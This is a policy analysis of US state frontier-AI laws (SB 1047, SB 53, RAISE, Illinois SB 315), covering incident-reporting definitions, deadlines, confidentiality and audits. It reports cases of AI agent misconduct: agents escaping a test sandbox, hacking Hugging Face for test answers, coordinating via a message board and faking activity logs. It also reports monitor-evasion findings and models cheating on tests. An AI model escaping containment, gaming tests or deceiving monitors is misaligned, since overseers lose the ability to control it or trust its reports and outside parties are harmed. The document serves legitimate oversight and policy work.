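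The identities of a caller to the attorney general's hotline and the caller's employer are confidential during the initial review, according to a California Senate committee analysis. A tip is of little use if nobody in the office understands it, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* argues that the office must be able to test a claim that a model has evaded its developer's control. It also reports that the office was hiring an AI expert.

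RAISE as amended leaves out whistleblowers, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law, a general statute, fills much of the gap. It protects employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a violation or about a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". This gives the network engineer and an outside tester better protection than SB 53 does. But section 740 doesn't require an anonymous channel inside the company, and it is of little use to the many frontier AI staff who work in California.

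### Is the secrecy worth its cost?

According to SB 53's findings, confidentiality is justified because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is persuasive for some documents. For example, a frank account of how a model might evade its monitors would help anyone who wanted to make it do so.

Confidentiality should also make companies more candid, since a developer will write more openly for one government office than for its competitors and the press. This benefit is limited because a records exemption doesn't stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding the same document in court. It is probably smaller in New York, where a developer must expect the attorney general to read what it sends to DIGIT. California's rule encourages more candour, but it also makes it harder for the enforcer to get information.

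Outsiders can't check confidential documents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on media reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex because both the framework and the model's safety report were public. Watchdogs can't check an internal-use summary this way because only the government sees it.

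The record from 2026 supports the objection. On 10 August, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains how to submit incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no count of either.

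Voluntary disclosure has given the public some of the missing information. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack itself, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. But OpenAI's outside investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or response. Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

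Secrecy also works against SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, in which companies disclose their practices and government bodies verify what they claim. The internal-use summaries may hold the best evidence about the most advanced models, but they go to an office with no express power to show them to the legislature that would write the policy.

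The annual reports will help only a little. From January 2027, OES must publish anonymised totals for incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports, but neither office has to cover internal-use summaries. New York's first report, due in 2028, may include anything DIGIT considers relevant to safety. Both states could publish which developers had sent a summary and when without exposing secrets, and that would answer at least part of Bauer-Kahan's question.

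## Reporting safety incidents: what counts and how fast

Incident reports are meant to alert the states to urgent problems that can't wait for the quarterly summaries. California gives a developer 15 days to file one, and New York gives 72 hours. But no deadline starts until an event meets the legal definition of an incident, and the definition the two states share leaves out most early warnings.

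### Incidents under SB 1047 and RAISE as passed

The California Legislature's SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by means of any of the following:

- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or escape of the model's weights
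- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of the model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

An incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. If the police arrested a customer who had been using a model to plan a nerve-gas attack, the developer would probably have had to report it as soon as it heard about it, even though the attack never took place.

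The word "demonstrably" limits what the list covers. Agents often do things nobody requested, such as deleting the wrong folder, but deleting a folder rarely makes mass casualties more likely.

RAISE as passed, the New York State Senate's S6953-B, has nearly the same list as SB 1047. It adds any known case of critical harm, and its last item covers any unauthorised use. Under RAISE, the incident must provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whereas SB 1047 requires the incident itself to increase the risk.

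This difference matters when an accident reveals a danger that was already there. Suppose a model in public use turns out to have been disabling its own monitoring for months. The discovery is evidence that the model is more dangerous than people thought, but it doesn't increase the danger. RAISE as passed fits this case well, while a developer under SB 1047 could argue that nothing had increased the risk.

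### Incidents under SB 53 and RAISE as amended

The California Legislature's SB 53 replaced this list with four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- **Catastrophe:** harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
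- **Deception:** a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate bill S8828) copies the definition. Illinois's SB 315 also uses it, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an Institute for Law & AI analysis.

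The weights, catastrophe and loss-of-control categories all require actual harm, but the amount varies oddly. A single minor injury is enough for the weights and loss-of-control categories, but property damage alone never is. If an agent escapes its operator's control and destroys $900 million of a company's data without injuring anyone, the loss-of-control category doesn't apply, and neither does the catastrophe category, because the loss is below $1 billion.

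Even the catastrophe category is unclear in some cases. If a terrorist uses a model's expert help to release a chemical weapon and ten people die, a strict reading would say that no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the term covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A looser reading would count the attack because the foreseeable danger came about, even though it killed fewer people than it might have. California's rule of liberal interpretation, which New York's law lacks, favours the looser reading.

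SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a second, broader definition of a safety incident. It covers any foundation model and also includes thefts of weights that result in property damage or loss. This definition only helps determine which employees the chapter protects, so it doesn't add to what a company must report. It may be left over from an earlier draft, but a court would probably treat the difference as deliberate and not extend the reporting rule to property loss.

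Deception is the only category that can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it has several conditions. The model must deceive its developer, so the category excludes a model that openly ignores its controls or lies only to a customer. In the nerve-gas example, the model did what its user wanted and hid nothing from its developer, so none of the four categories applies.

Most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident applies only after a risk has turned into harm, which fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for requiring reports. The bill's findings describe timely reporting as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks" and to help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge.

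### What starts the clock

| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reports** | Developer of a covered model | Large developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| **Clock starts** | On learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Same as SB 1047 | On discovering the incident | On determining that it occurred, or learning facts supporting a reasonable belief |
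| **Deadline** | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| **Recipient** | Attorney General | Attorney General; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | OES | DIGIT |
| **Imminent danger to life** | No separate rule | No separate rule | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |

SB 53 doesn't specify whether a developer "discovers" an incident when it learns what happened or when it works out that the event meets the definition. For example, engineers might notice on the 1st of a month that an agent has falsified a log, and the safety team might conclude on the 20th that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The company could argue that it discovered the incident on the 20th and had 15 days from then to report it. Under the RAISE Act, the facts known on the 1st might already support a reasonable belief that an incident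 had occurred, in which case the report would be due on the 4th.

New York nearly adopted a weaker reporting deadline. When Hochul signed the original bill, she said the agreed change would require a report within 72 hours of a "determination that a critical safety incident has occurred", according to Berman and Oberfield. If only a determination could start the 72 hours, a company could delay its report by keeping its investigation open. S8828 kept reasonable belief as an alternative trigger, as in the version of RAISE that passed. Because it joins the two triggers with "or", a company might argue that it can choose the later one, but that reading would give the reasonable-belief trigger almost no effect.

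The 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses the danger, and every kind of critical safety incident except deception requires harm that has already happened. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will use the model to poison a city's water supply tomorrow. Nobody has been hurt yet, so there is no critical safety incident, and these two laws wouldn't require the developer to call the police, though almost any developer would do so anyway.

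When the 24-hour rule applies, the developer must tell an authority suited to the incident, such as the police, and that authority may not be OES or DIGIT. Neither law clearly lets this warning replace the ordinary report, so a cautious developer would file both.

Both states may also let developers follow a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. In New York, a developer that follows the federal rule must send DIGIT a copy of each report when it submits the report to the federal government. California has no such requirement, so OES could stop receiving reports from developers that follow the federal rule.

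### A theft of weights discovered on a Monday

Suppose a large developer confirms at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the weights of its best model. The company's tests have shown that the model can give expert help with biological weapons, so the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm. A week later, the thieves use the model in a cyberattack that shuts down hospital equipment and injures several patients. The developer learns at 9 a.m. the next day that its model was used in the attack.

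| Date | Event | SB 1047 and RAISE as passed | SB 53 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Monday 1 March** | Developer confirms the theft | 72-hour clock starts | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| **Thursday 4 March** | | Report due by 9 a.m. | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| **Monday 8 March** | Attack injures patients | Already reported | Developer doesn't yet know | Developer doesn't yet know |
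| **Tuesday 9 March** | Developer learns of its model's role | Already reported | 15-day clock starts | 72-hour clock starts |
| **Friday 12 March** | | | | Report due by 9 a.m. |
| **Wednesday 24 March** | | | Report due | |

If the thieves are still attacking other hospitals on 9 March, both enacted laws also require the developer to warn an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on 10 March.

Under the older texts, the state would have known about the theft four days before the attack and could have warned hospitals or helped to trace the weights. Under RAISE as amended, New York might not learn of the theft until 11 days after the company does, and under SB 53, California might not learn of it until 23 days after. If the thieves never injure anyone or cause other harm large enough to count as a catastrophe, the company never has to tell either state.

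New York's shorter deadline has some value here. Once patients are hurt, the hospital and the police know about the attack, but perhaps only the developer knows that the attackers used a stolen frontier model. The shorter deadline would get that information to investigators 12 days earlier.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

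METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. According to Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, about 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Nobody is known to have been physically injured.

### How the older definitions would have applied

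Under SB 1047, the attack fits two items on the list. The agents acted autonomously in a way that nobody had requested, since OpenAI had told them to hack test targets, not another company. A technical control also failed, namely the isolation of the test environment. The item on weights doesn't seem to apply, because OpenAI's weights apparently didn't escape with the agents. The item on unauthorised use doesn't seem to apply either, because the agents weren't trying to cause a critical harm. The attack still counts even though it happened during a test, because SB 1047's definition of an incident has no exception for evaluations.

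It is harder to say whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. OpenAI could have argued that the attack only revealed what the models could already do. The attorney general could have replied that hundreds of hacking agents loose on the internet with their safeguards off are themselves a danger. The attorney general's argument seems stronger. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident.

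The attack more easily counts as a safety incident under the RAISE Act as passed. The act's threshold for critical harm is higher, but an incident only has to be evidence of an increased risk of that harm, and the attack shows that capable agents will leave a secure environment and attack strangers to reach a goal. However, that law was not in force in July 2026.

Either text might have required a report before the attack. If the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May was already a critical failure of controls that raised the risk of critical harm, the 72-hour reporting period would have started then.

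### How the current definition applies

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was clearly right about three of the four categories. The weights category doesn't apply because nobody stole or tampered with the weights and nobody was injured. The attack did far less damage than the catastrophe category requires. OpenAI arguably did lose control of its models, but loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured.

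That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena examined element by element soon after the attack. They found it unclear whether the law covered the event, but later evidence has changed the answers on some elements.

They were unsure whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, partly because it wasn't clear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's findings about the logs resolve much of this uncertainty, because a faked activity log is deceptive and would likely defeat the developer's monitoring.

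The next element is that the exception for evaluations must not apply. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and Arnold and Llerena concluded that this element was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

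Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat, and that a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

On the other side, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what the model does, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control. The agents did both, though not at the scale the definition requires. But the deception category requires evidence of increased risk, not the harm itself. The bill's findings on emerging risks and its rule of liberal interpretation also support this reading.

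METR's report has strengthened the case for a duty to report since Snow testified, though a court could still rule either way. Snow's statement doesn't bind the attorney general, who enforces the law and announced his own investigation of the attack, according to Mission Local. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed a report later, because SB 53 keeps these reports confidential.

If a similar attack happened in 2027, it would be just as unclear whether RAISE as amended required a report. The 72-hour deadline would apply only if the attack met the deception test.

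### What OpenAI asked California to change

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web. OpenAI published its own request on LinkedIn on 21 August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the wording, which contains two proposals:

- Developers should have to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents, defined as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.
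- The law should strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development, specifically to stop models from circumventing the developer's internal security controls.

The quoted request is about monitoring and security. It wouldn't broaden the definition of a critical safety incident or add a duty to report to OES, so a developer could meet the monitoring and security requirements without telling the state about an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

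On 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company had also advocated "prompt written notice to affected parties" in California. A developer would have to notify another organisation, but not the state, if the developer's model broke through that organisation's security without permission during development or evaluation and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. Lehane also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents but did not specify which ones.

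The September wording is broader than the August one. If an agent hijacks a company's website but takes no confidential information, the agent has altered a protected system, so the company would get a notice. The August definition wouldn't cover this, because it requires a potential compromise of confidential information. Neither version covers a model that escapes its test environment and is caught before it reaches anyone else.

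Notifying victims would still be an improvement. Hugging Face discovered the attack without OpenAI's help, but a smaller company might never notice that an agent had been in its systems. A monitoring duty would also help, because in all four texts the reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident, which gives the developer a reason not to look too closely.

The main objection is cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that such rules would impose more costs on smaller developers. OpenAI has said its new safeguards cause "great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost is a reasonable objection to mandatory monitoring but a weak one to broader reporting, because SB 53's reports contain only the date, the reasons the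 event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

California doesn't seem to have changed SB 53's incident rules in 2026. OpenAI requested the changes in the last days of the legislative session, and The Next Web reported doubts that they could pass in time. Lehane's September essay endorses four other bills the California legislature had passed, which cover independent assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and DNA-synthesis screening. None of them, as he describes them, changes what a developer must report. In November, Ziosi and colleagues still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

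SB 53 has no obvious built-in way to correct the problem. Its annual review covers only which models and developers it regulates, not what counts as an incident, although a spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OES can adopt regulations that accept federal reporting rules, but it has no express power to broaden the definition of an incident. New York has more flexibility, because S8828 lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements.

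### Deadlines matter less than definitions

If California had adopted New York's 72-hour deadline in 2025 and changed nothing else, OES would still have considered the Hugging Face attack not covered by the law. OpenAI would probably have owed the state a report by early August if California had kept its 15-day deadline but used the incident definition from RAISE as passed.

A shorter deadline may make the information worse. Three days into an incident, engineers may still be trying to stop it and may not know what caused it. Both enacted laws allow a developer to file an amended report when it learns more, but neither requires one. The state could receive only a hurried report that lists the cause as unknown, unless DIGIT uses its rulemaking power to require follow-up information.

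Extending the rules to unreleased models, the part of OpenAI's request that drew the most attention, would also change less than it seems to, because SB 53 already covers incidents with models that a developer uses only internally. This is why the report must mention internal use. SB 53 does leave a gap for models in training, because a model becomes a frontier model only once its training passes 10^26 operations. If a model escapes at 8×10^25 operations, the developer doesn't have to report it, although SB 53 encourages voluntary reporting.

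### Too many reports or too few

OES defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying the legislature never meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity problems. It has a point. Arnold and Llerena note METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. A definition that covered every such attempt would make the important cases hard to find.

If a developer runs ten million agent sessions a month and an agent gets around some control in one of every 100,000, there would be 100 such events a month, or 1,200 a year. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one official about two-thirds of a working year, and ten such developers would occupy about seven officials. A state could afford that, but officials tired from reading so many reports might treat the one dangerous incident like all the others. Reporting would also take time from the developers'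 engineers, possibly while an incident was still going on.

Too few reports create a different problem. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of them. California learned of them from company announcements and the press. KQED points out that officials can't tell how often similar incidents have happened at companies that didn't disclose them. A state that hears only about deaths and injuries also can't spot a pattern in time to act on it.

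The current rules lean much too far towards too few reports. An unnecessary report takes a few hours of work, while a missing one can leave other companies exposed to a failure that their competitor has already seen. The deception test also has the order backwards, as Arnold and Llerena argue, because nobody can tell whether an event demonstrates a materially increased risk without the details that a report is supposed to provide.

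They propose covering more kinds of incident while making most reports less burdensome and allowing more time for them. Only the most severe incidents would need a rapid response, and companies could send a simple notice first and a full account once the incident was over. The EU Code of Practice already varies its deadlines by severity.

California could build a version of this from rules it already has. Developers would have to report stolen weights and break-ins at other organisations within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. Large developers could list lesser failures, such as an agent that got around a control but stayed inside the company, in an attachment to the internal-use summary they already send OES every three months. OES would then receive the 1,200 events in the example as four lists a year.

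## Independent audits: required, dropped and revived

A developer writes its own framework, transparency reports and incident reports. An independent audit lets an outsider check them against the developer's internal records. SB 1047 would have required an audit every year. SB 53 and RAISE each had an audit clause in an earlier draft, but neither final law has one. In 2026, audits returned in an Illinois statute and in a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House.

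### Audits and evaluations

An audit checks whether a company has followed the rules that apply to it, while an evaluation measures what a model can do. Suppose a developer promises that biologists will spend two weeks trying to get weapons advice from each new model. Their work is an evaluation. An auditor would read the contracts, the test logs and the minutes of the release meeting to find out whether the tests took place and whether managers acted on the results.

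A developer can pass an audit even though its model did alarmingly well in an evaluation, as long as it recorded the result and added the safeguards its plan called for, and it can fail with a harmless model if it skipped the tests. The clauses in the American bills concern audits, whereas the EU Code of Practice relies on external evaluation.

### How an audit under SB 1047 would have worked

From 1 January 2026, the California Legislature's 2024 bill would have required every developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor each year. The developer would have chosen the auditor and presumably paid the bill. The auditor had a right to see unredacted material as far as the work required it, so a company could not have withheld test results by calling them trade secrets. The report had to contain:

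- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any violations the auditor found, with recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had real power
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

The audit covered all the safety duties in section 22603, from cybersecurity and shutdown to the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Some of these were easy to check, because the bill required protocols that an outsider could verify. An auditor could compare the promised tests with the test records, for example. But the auditor also had to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care and whether a released model posed an unreasonable risk. Those judgments are close to the ones a court would make, and auditors had no settled standard for them.

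A company would have needed an audit every year even if it used its model only internally. The duty to file yearly compliance statements covered only models in commercial or public use.

The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send the same copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full version. The bill set no deadline for publication and did not require the developer to follow the auditor's recommendations. A bad report would not by itself have stopped a release, but it would have given the attorney general evidence to use in court.

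SB 1047 required California's Government Operations Agency to issue binding rules for auditors by 1 January 2027, subject to approval by the Board of Frontier Models. The rules had to cover auditors' integrity and independence, among other things. Audits were due to start a year before that deadline, so the first auditors might have had only "best practices" to follow. The bill doesn't define "independent", so until the rules were issued it would have been unclear whether a firm could audit a safety protocol after advising the developer on it.

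### Penalties for dishonest auditors

SB 1047 prohibited auditors from knowingly making a "material misrepresentation" in a report. The maximum penalties appear to have been $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations.

The penalty clause is carelessly drafted. It singles out paragraph (6), which requires the developer to publish the report, when the drafters almost certainly meant paragraph (7), which bans misrepresentation. This mistake would probably have done no harm, because the clause also penalises auditors who intentionally or recklessly break any of the other paragraphs, and a knowing misrepresentation is intentional. A more awkward mistake is that the $50,000 limit applies, as written, to "a first violation of Section 22604". That section regulates computing clusters, so the bill doesn't clearly limit the penalty for an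 auditor's first violation.

The state could have fined a dishonest auditor even if nobody was hurt, but it could have fined a developer for not hiring an auditor only if that violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Otherwise, the attorney general would have had to ask a court to order the audit.

### The audit clause in successive drafts

An early version of SB 1047 only set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) proposed making audits mandatory from 2028. Before using or releasing a covered model, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor.

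According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". That was literally true, since the state would have approved auditors, not models. But developers could not have released a model without a certificate, so private auditors would have had something close to a veto. The final bill brought the first audits forward by two years, to 2026, and dropped both the certificate and the accreditation scheme, so auditors could no longer have blocked a release.

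The New York State Senate's first print of the RAISE Act, from March 2025, copied most of SB 1047's audit clause, including the four things the audit report had to contain. It left out the state rules for auditors and the penalties on them. A developer had to report its total spending on training compute at the same time as the audit report, and the maximum fine for violating the act was a percentage of that spending.

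SB 53 gained an audit clause in July 2025 but had lost it by early September. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's author, Scott Wiener, agreed to annual audits from 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol and whether the protocol was clear enough to support "meaningful conclusions" about the developer's safety practices. The clarity check might have caught the ambiguous wording behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute before OpenAI released the model.

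| | SB 1047, final text | RAISE as introduced | SB 53, July 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First audit** | 2026 | When the act took effect, or 90 days after a developer qualified | 2030 |
| **Auditor checks** | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Compliance with the developer's own protocol, and its clarity |
| **Attorney general receives** | Redacted report, full report on request | Redacted report, full report on request | High-level summary within 30 days |
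| **Public sees** | Redacted report | Redacted report | Anonymised information in a yearly state report |
| **Penalties on auditors** | Yes | None specified | Yes |

An audit can't be stricter than the rules it checks. In the earlier example, the lax lab followed a weak plan, and the careful lab promised four weeks of tests but ran only one. Under SB 1047, the auditor should have reported both, the lax lab because its plan fell short of reasonable care. Under the SB 53 proposal, the lax lab would have passed if its plan was clear, and only the careful lab would have failed.

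### Did the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 require audits?

S6953-B, the version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed and Governor Hochul signed, has no audit clause. Its section on developers' duties covers preparations before deployment, the release ban, an annual review by the developer itself, incident reports and false statements. The definition of "appropriate redactions" referred to audit reports in the first print, but now refers only to the safety protocol.

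Cooley's account of the original act is therefore wrong on this point, and MultiState's is right. The trade press made the same mistake before Hochul signed the bill. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that a qualified third party would have to review safety plans. S6953-B does mention third parties, which may have added to the confusion. For example, it requires test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, but it doesn't require anyone to hire a third party to repeat them.

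California's legislative staff also mistakenly thought RAISE required audits, and this may have affected SB 53. In July 2025, a month after New York's legislature passed RAISE without an audit requirement, the committee's analysis called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between RAISE and SB 53. Its footnote links to an earlier print of the New York bill. The analysis treats the passage of RAISE as a sign that auditing matters, and a few pages later it adds an audit clause to SB 53. The committee had other reasons for the clause, but it was partly following a requirement that New York had already dropped.

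### What the enacted laws still require

SB 53 and RAISE as amended require large frontier developers only to describe how they use third parties, in their frameworks, and how far third-party evaluators were involved, in their transparency reports. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the use of third parties among the topics developers' plans must cover. This requirement comes from the agreed amendment and was not in the text Hochul signed in December.

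These disclosures cover evaluation, and neither law requires an outsider to check the company's compliance. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still meet the transparency rule.

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a much more informative disclosure. Developers would have had to state how much access evaluators had before release and for how long, whether the evaluators were independent, and what limits the company had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and officials. If a company gave an outside firm five days with a model and a contract that forbade publication, it would have had to disclose both facts under the July text, but under the final text it may only have to say that an outside firm tested the model before release.

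The same version barred developers from using contracts to keep firms that assess catastrophic risk from reporting concerns to the attorney general. Late amendments removed this protection.

### Why lawmakers dropped audits

The public record contains little explanation of why the audits were dropped. SB 1047's audit requirement never became law because Newsom vetoed the whole bill. The long extract from his veto message in the July 2025 analysis doesn't mention audits.

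The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a second analysis written in September, states that the drafters removed the 2030 audits and much else from the bill "to address opposition concerns", but doesn't identify which opponents objected to audits or why. New York's bill prints include no reasons for removing the audit clause. ASIS International reported that New York's sponsors had designed their bill to avoid discouraging innovation among startups and academic researchers, but this doesn't explain the removal, since the audit clause applied only to large developers and exempted academic research.

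The best evidence of what opponents thought comes from public comments on the March 2025 draft of California's expert report on frontier AI. The final report, which the committee quotes, records three worries: an "immature third-party evaluation ecosystem", a lack of evaluation standards and measurement science, and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. Critics of other California AI bills had also objected that there were too few auditors.

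The expert report notes that some of the comments used "audits" to mean third-party evaluations. This weakens the objection. Nobody yet knows how to measure reliably whether a model would help a terrorist, which is a serious problem for evaluators, but an auditor can still check whether a company ran the tests it promised. The confusion also weakens the case for audits. The expert report praises third-party evaluation because thousands of people with different backgrounds can look for flaws in a model. That is a good argument for letting many outsiders test models, but it doesn't show that one audit firm reading confidential records would do much good.

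The committee replied that teachers don't let students grade their own exams. It also argued against waiting for an auditing market to develop, because a legal requirement would create the demand that leads firms to train auditors. The 2030 start date gave them about four years to do so. This was a reasonable answer to the shortage. The drafters later deleted the clause even though they could have kept the distant date, which suggests that opponents disliked more than the timing, but nothing in the committee's analyses confirms this.

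### Cost, confidentiality and who pays the auditor

Three other objections are common in debates about auditing, but the committee's analyses don't give any of them as a reason for removing SB 53's clause.

Cost is the weakest objection to requiring audits. If ten specialists each spent 1,000 hours on an audit, about half a working year, at $400 an hour, it would cost $4 million, or 0.8% of revenue for the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large. That cost would matter far more to a startup with $20 million in revenue, which SB 1047 would have covered if its model was large enough. Limiting audits to large developers, as the SB 53 proposal did, mostly solves this problem.

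Confidentiality is a better objection. An auditor with full access learns how a company protects its model weights and where its safeguards fail, so a careless audit firm would be an attractive target for spies. Business groups raised similar fears about other parts of SB 53, including the summaries developers send to the state about risks from internal use of their models. Every additional person with access adds some risk, though auditors could reduce it by working on the developer's premises and computers, and SB 1047 allowed redactions from the public report.

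The most serious objection is that the company being audited hires the auditor. An auditor that writes harsh reports may lose the client next year, and the market is so small that losing one client could ruin the auditor. SB 1047's penalties would have done little to offset this pressure, since a $50,000 penalty is little more than 1% of the $4 million fee in the example. To keep auditors independent, the bill relied mainly on rules that the state had yet to write.

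A legislature could let the developer pay for an audit without letting it choose the auditor. New York already funds its new AI office through fees on developers, according to the New York State Senate. The office could use the same kind of fee to hire auditors and assign them to companies, although the legislature would probably have to authorise this.

### Can outsiders audit a frontier developer?

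Recent work with OpenAI suggests that outside auditors can find safety problems if the company gives them enough access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. The two researchers who ran the test, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

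This was a test of safeguards, not a full compliance audit, but an auditor would need to discover the same kind of fact. Two people with good access found in less than a month that the company's monitoring left out a whole category of training. A framework might promise that the company monitors its agents, but a reader of the published document could not detect that gap.

Voluntary access has limits, though. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to agree not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. An auditor under SB 1047 could not have accepted that condition, because the bill required the auditor to assess compliance with all the safety duties and gave them access to any material they needed to do so.

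A law can therefore remove the access problem that commenters raised in 2025. The shortage of auditors also looks manageable while there are few large developers. If 12 companies each need ten specialists for half a year, annual audits would take 60 person-years of work. These specialists would be hard to find, because together they must understand machine learning, security and biology, and developers want to hire the same people. But finding them is a much smaller task than building an auditing profession for every business that uses AI.

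The lack of standards is the hardest of the three problems. Auditors can already check whether a company kept specific promises, but they can't yet reliably judge whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is reasonable, which SB 1047 would also have required. A first audit law would work best if it required detailed findings about what the company did and left the overall judgment about risk to regulators and courts.

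### Audits return in Illinois and Washington

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. SB 1047's would have started in 2026, and those in the SB 53 proposal in 2030. A company that sells its models nationwide will probably be audited under the Illinois law, even though California and New York don't require audits.

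If SB 315's audits measure developers against plans the developers write themselves, the audits will be narrower than SB 1047's, and a clear but lax plan will pass, as under the SB 53 proposal. The audits could still reveal when developers break their promises, which outsiders now have to infer from public documents.

The federal commitment is voluntary. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, as Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September.

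Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. SB 1047 had the same problem, but the state's rules could have come up to a year after the first audits. Internal controls were also one of the four subjects of an SB 1047 audit report, but that bill's auditors would have examined tests, safeguards and release decisions too.

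| | SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Would have been mandatory | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| **Who needs an auditor** | Every developer of a covered model | Large frontier developers | Six named companies |
| **Start** | January 2026 | 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |

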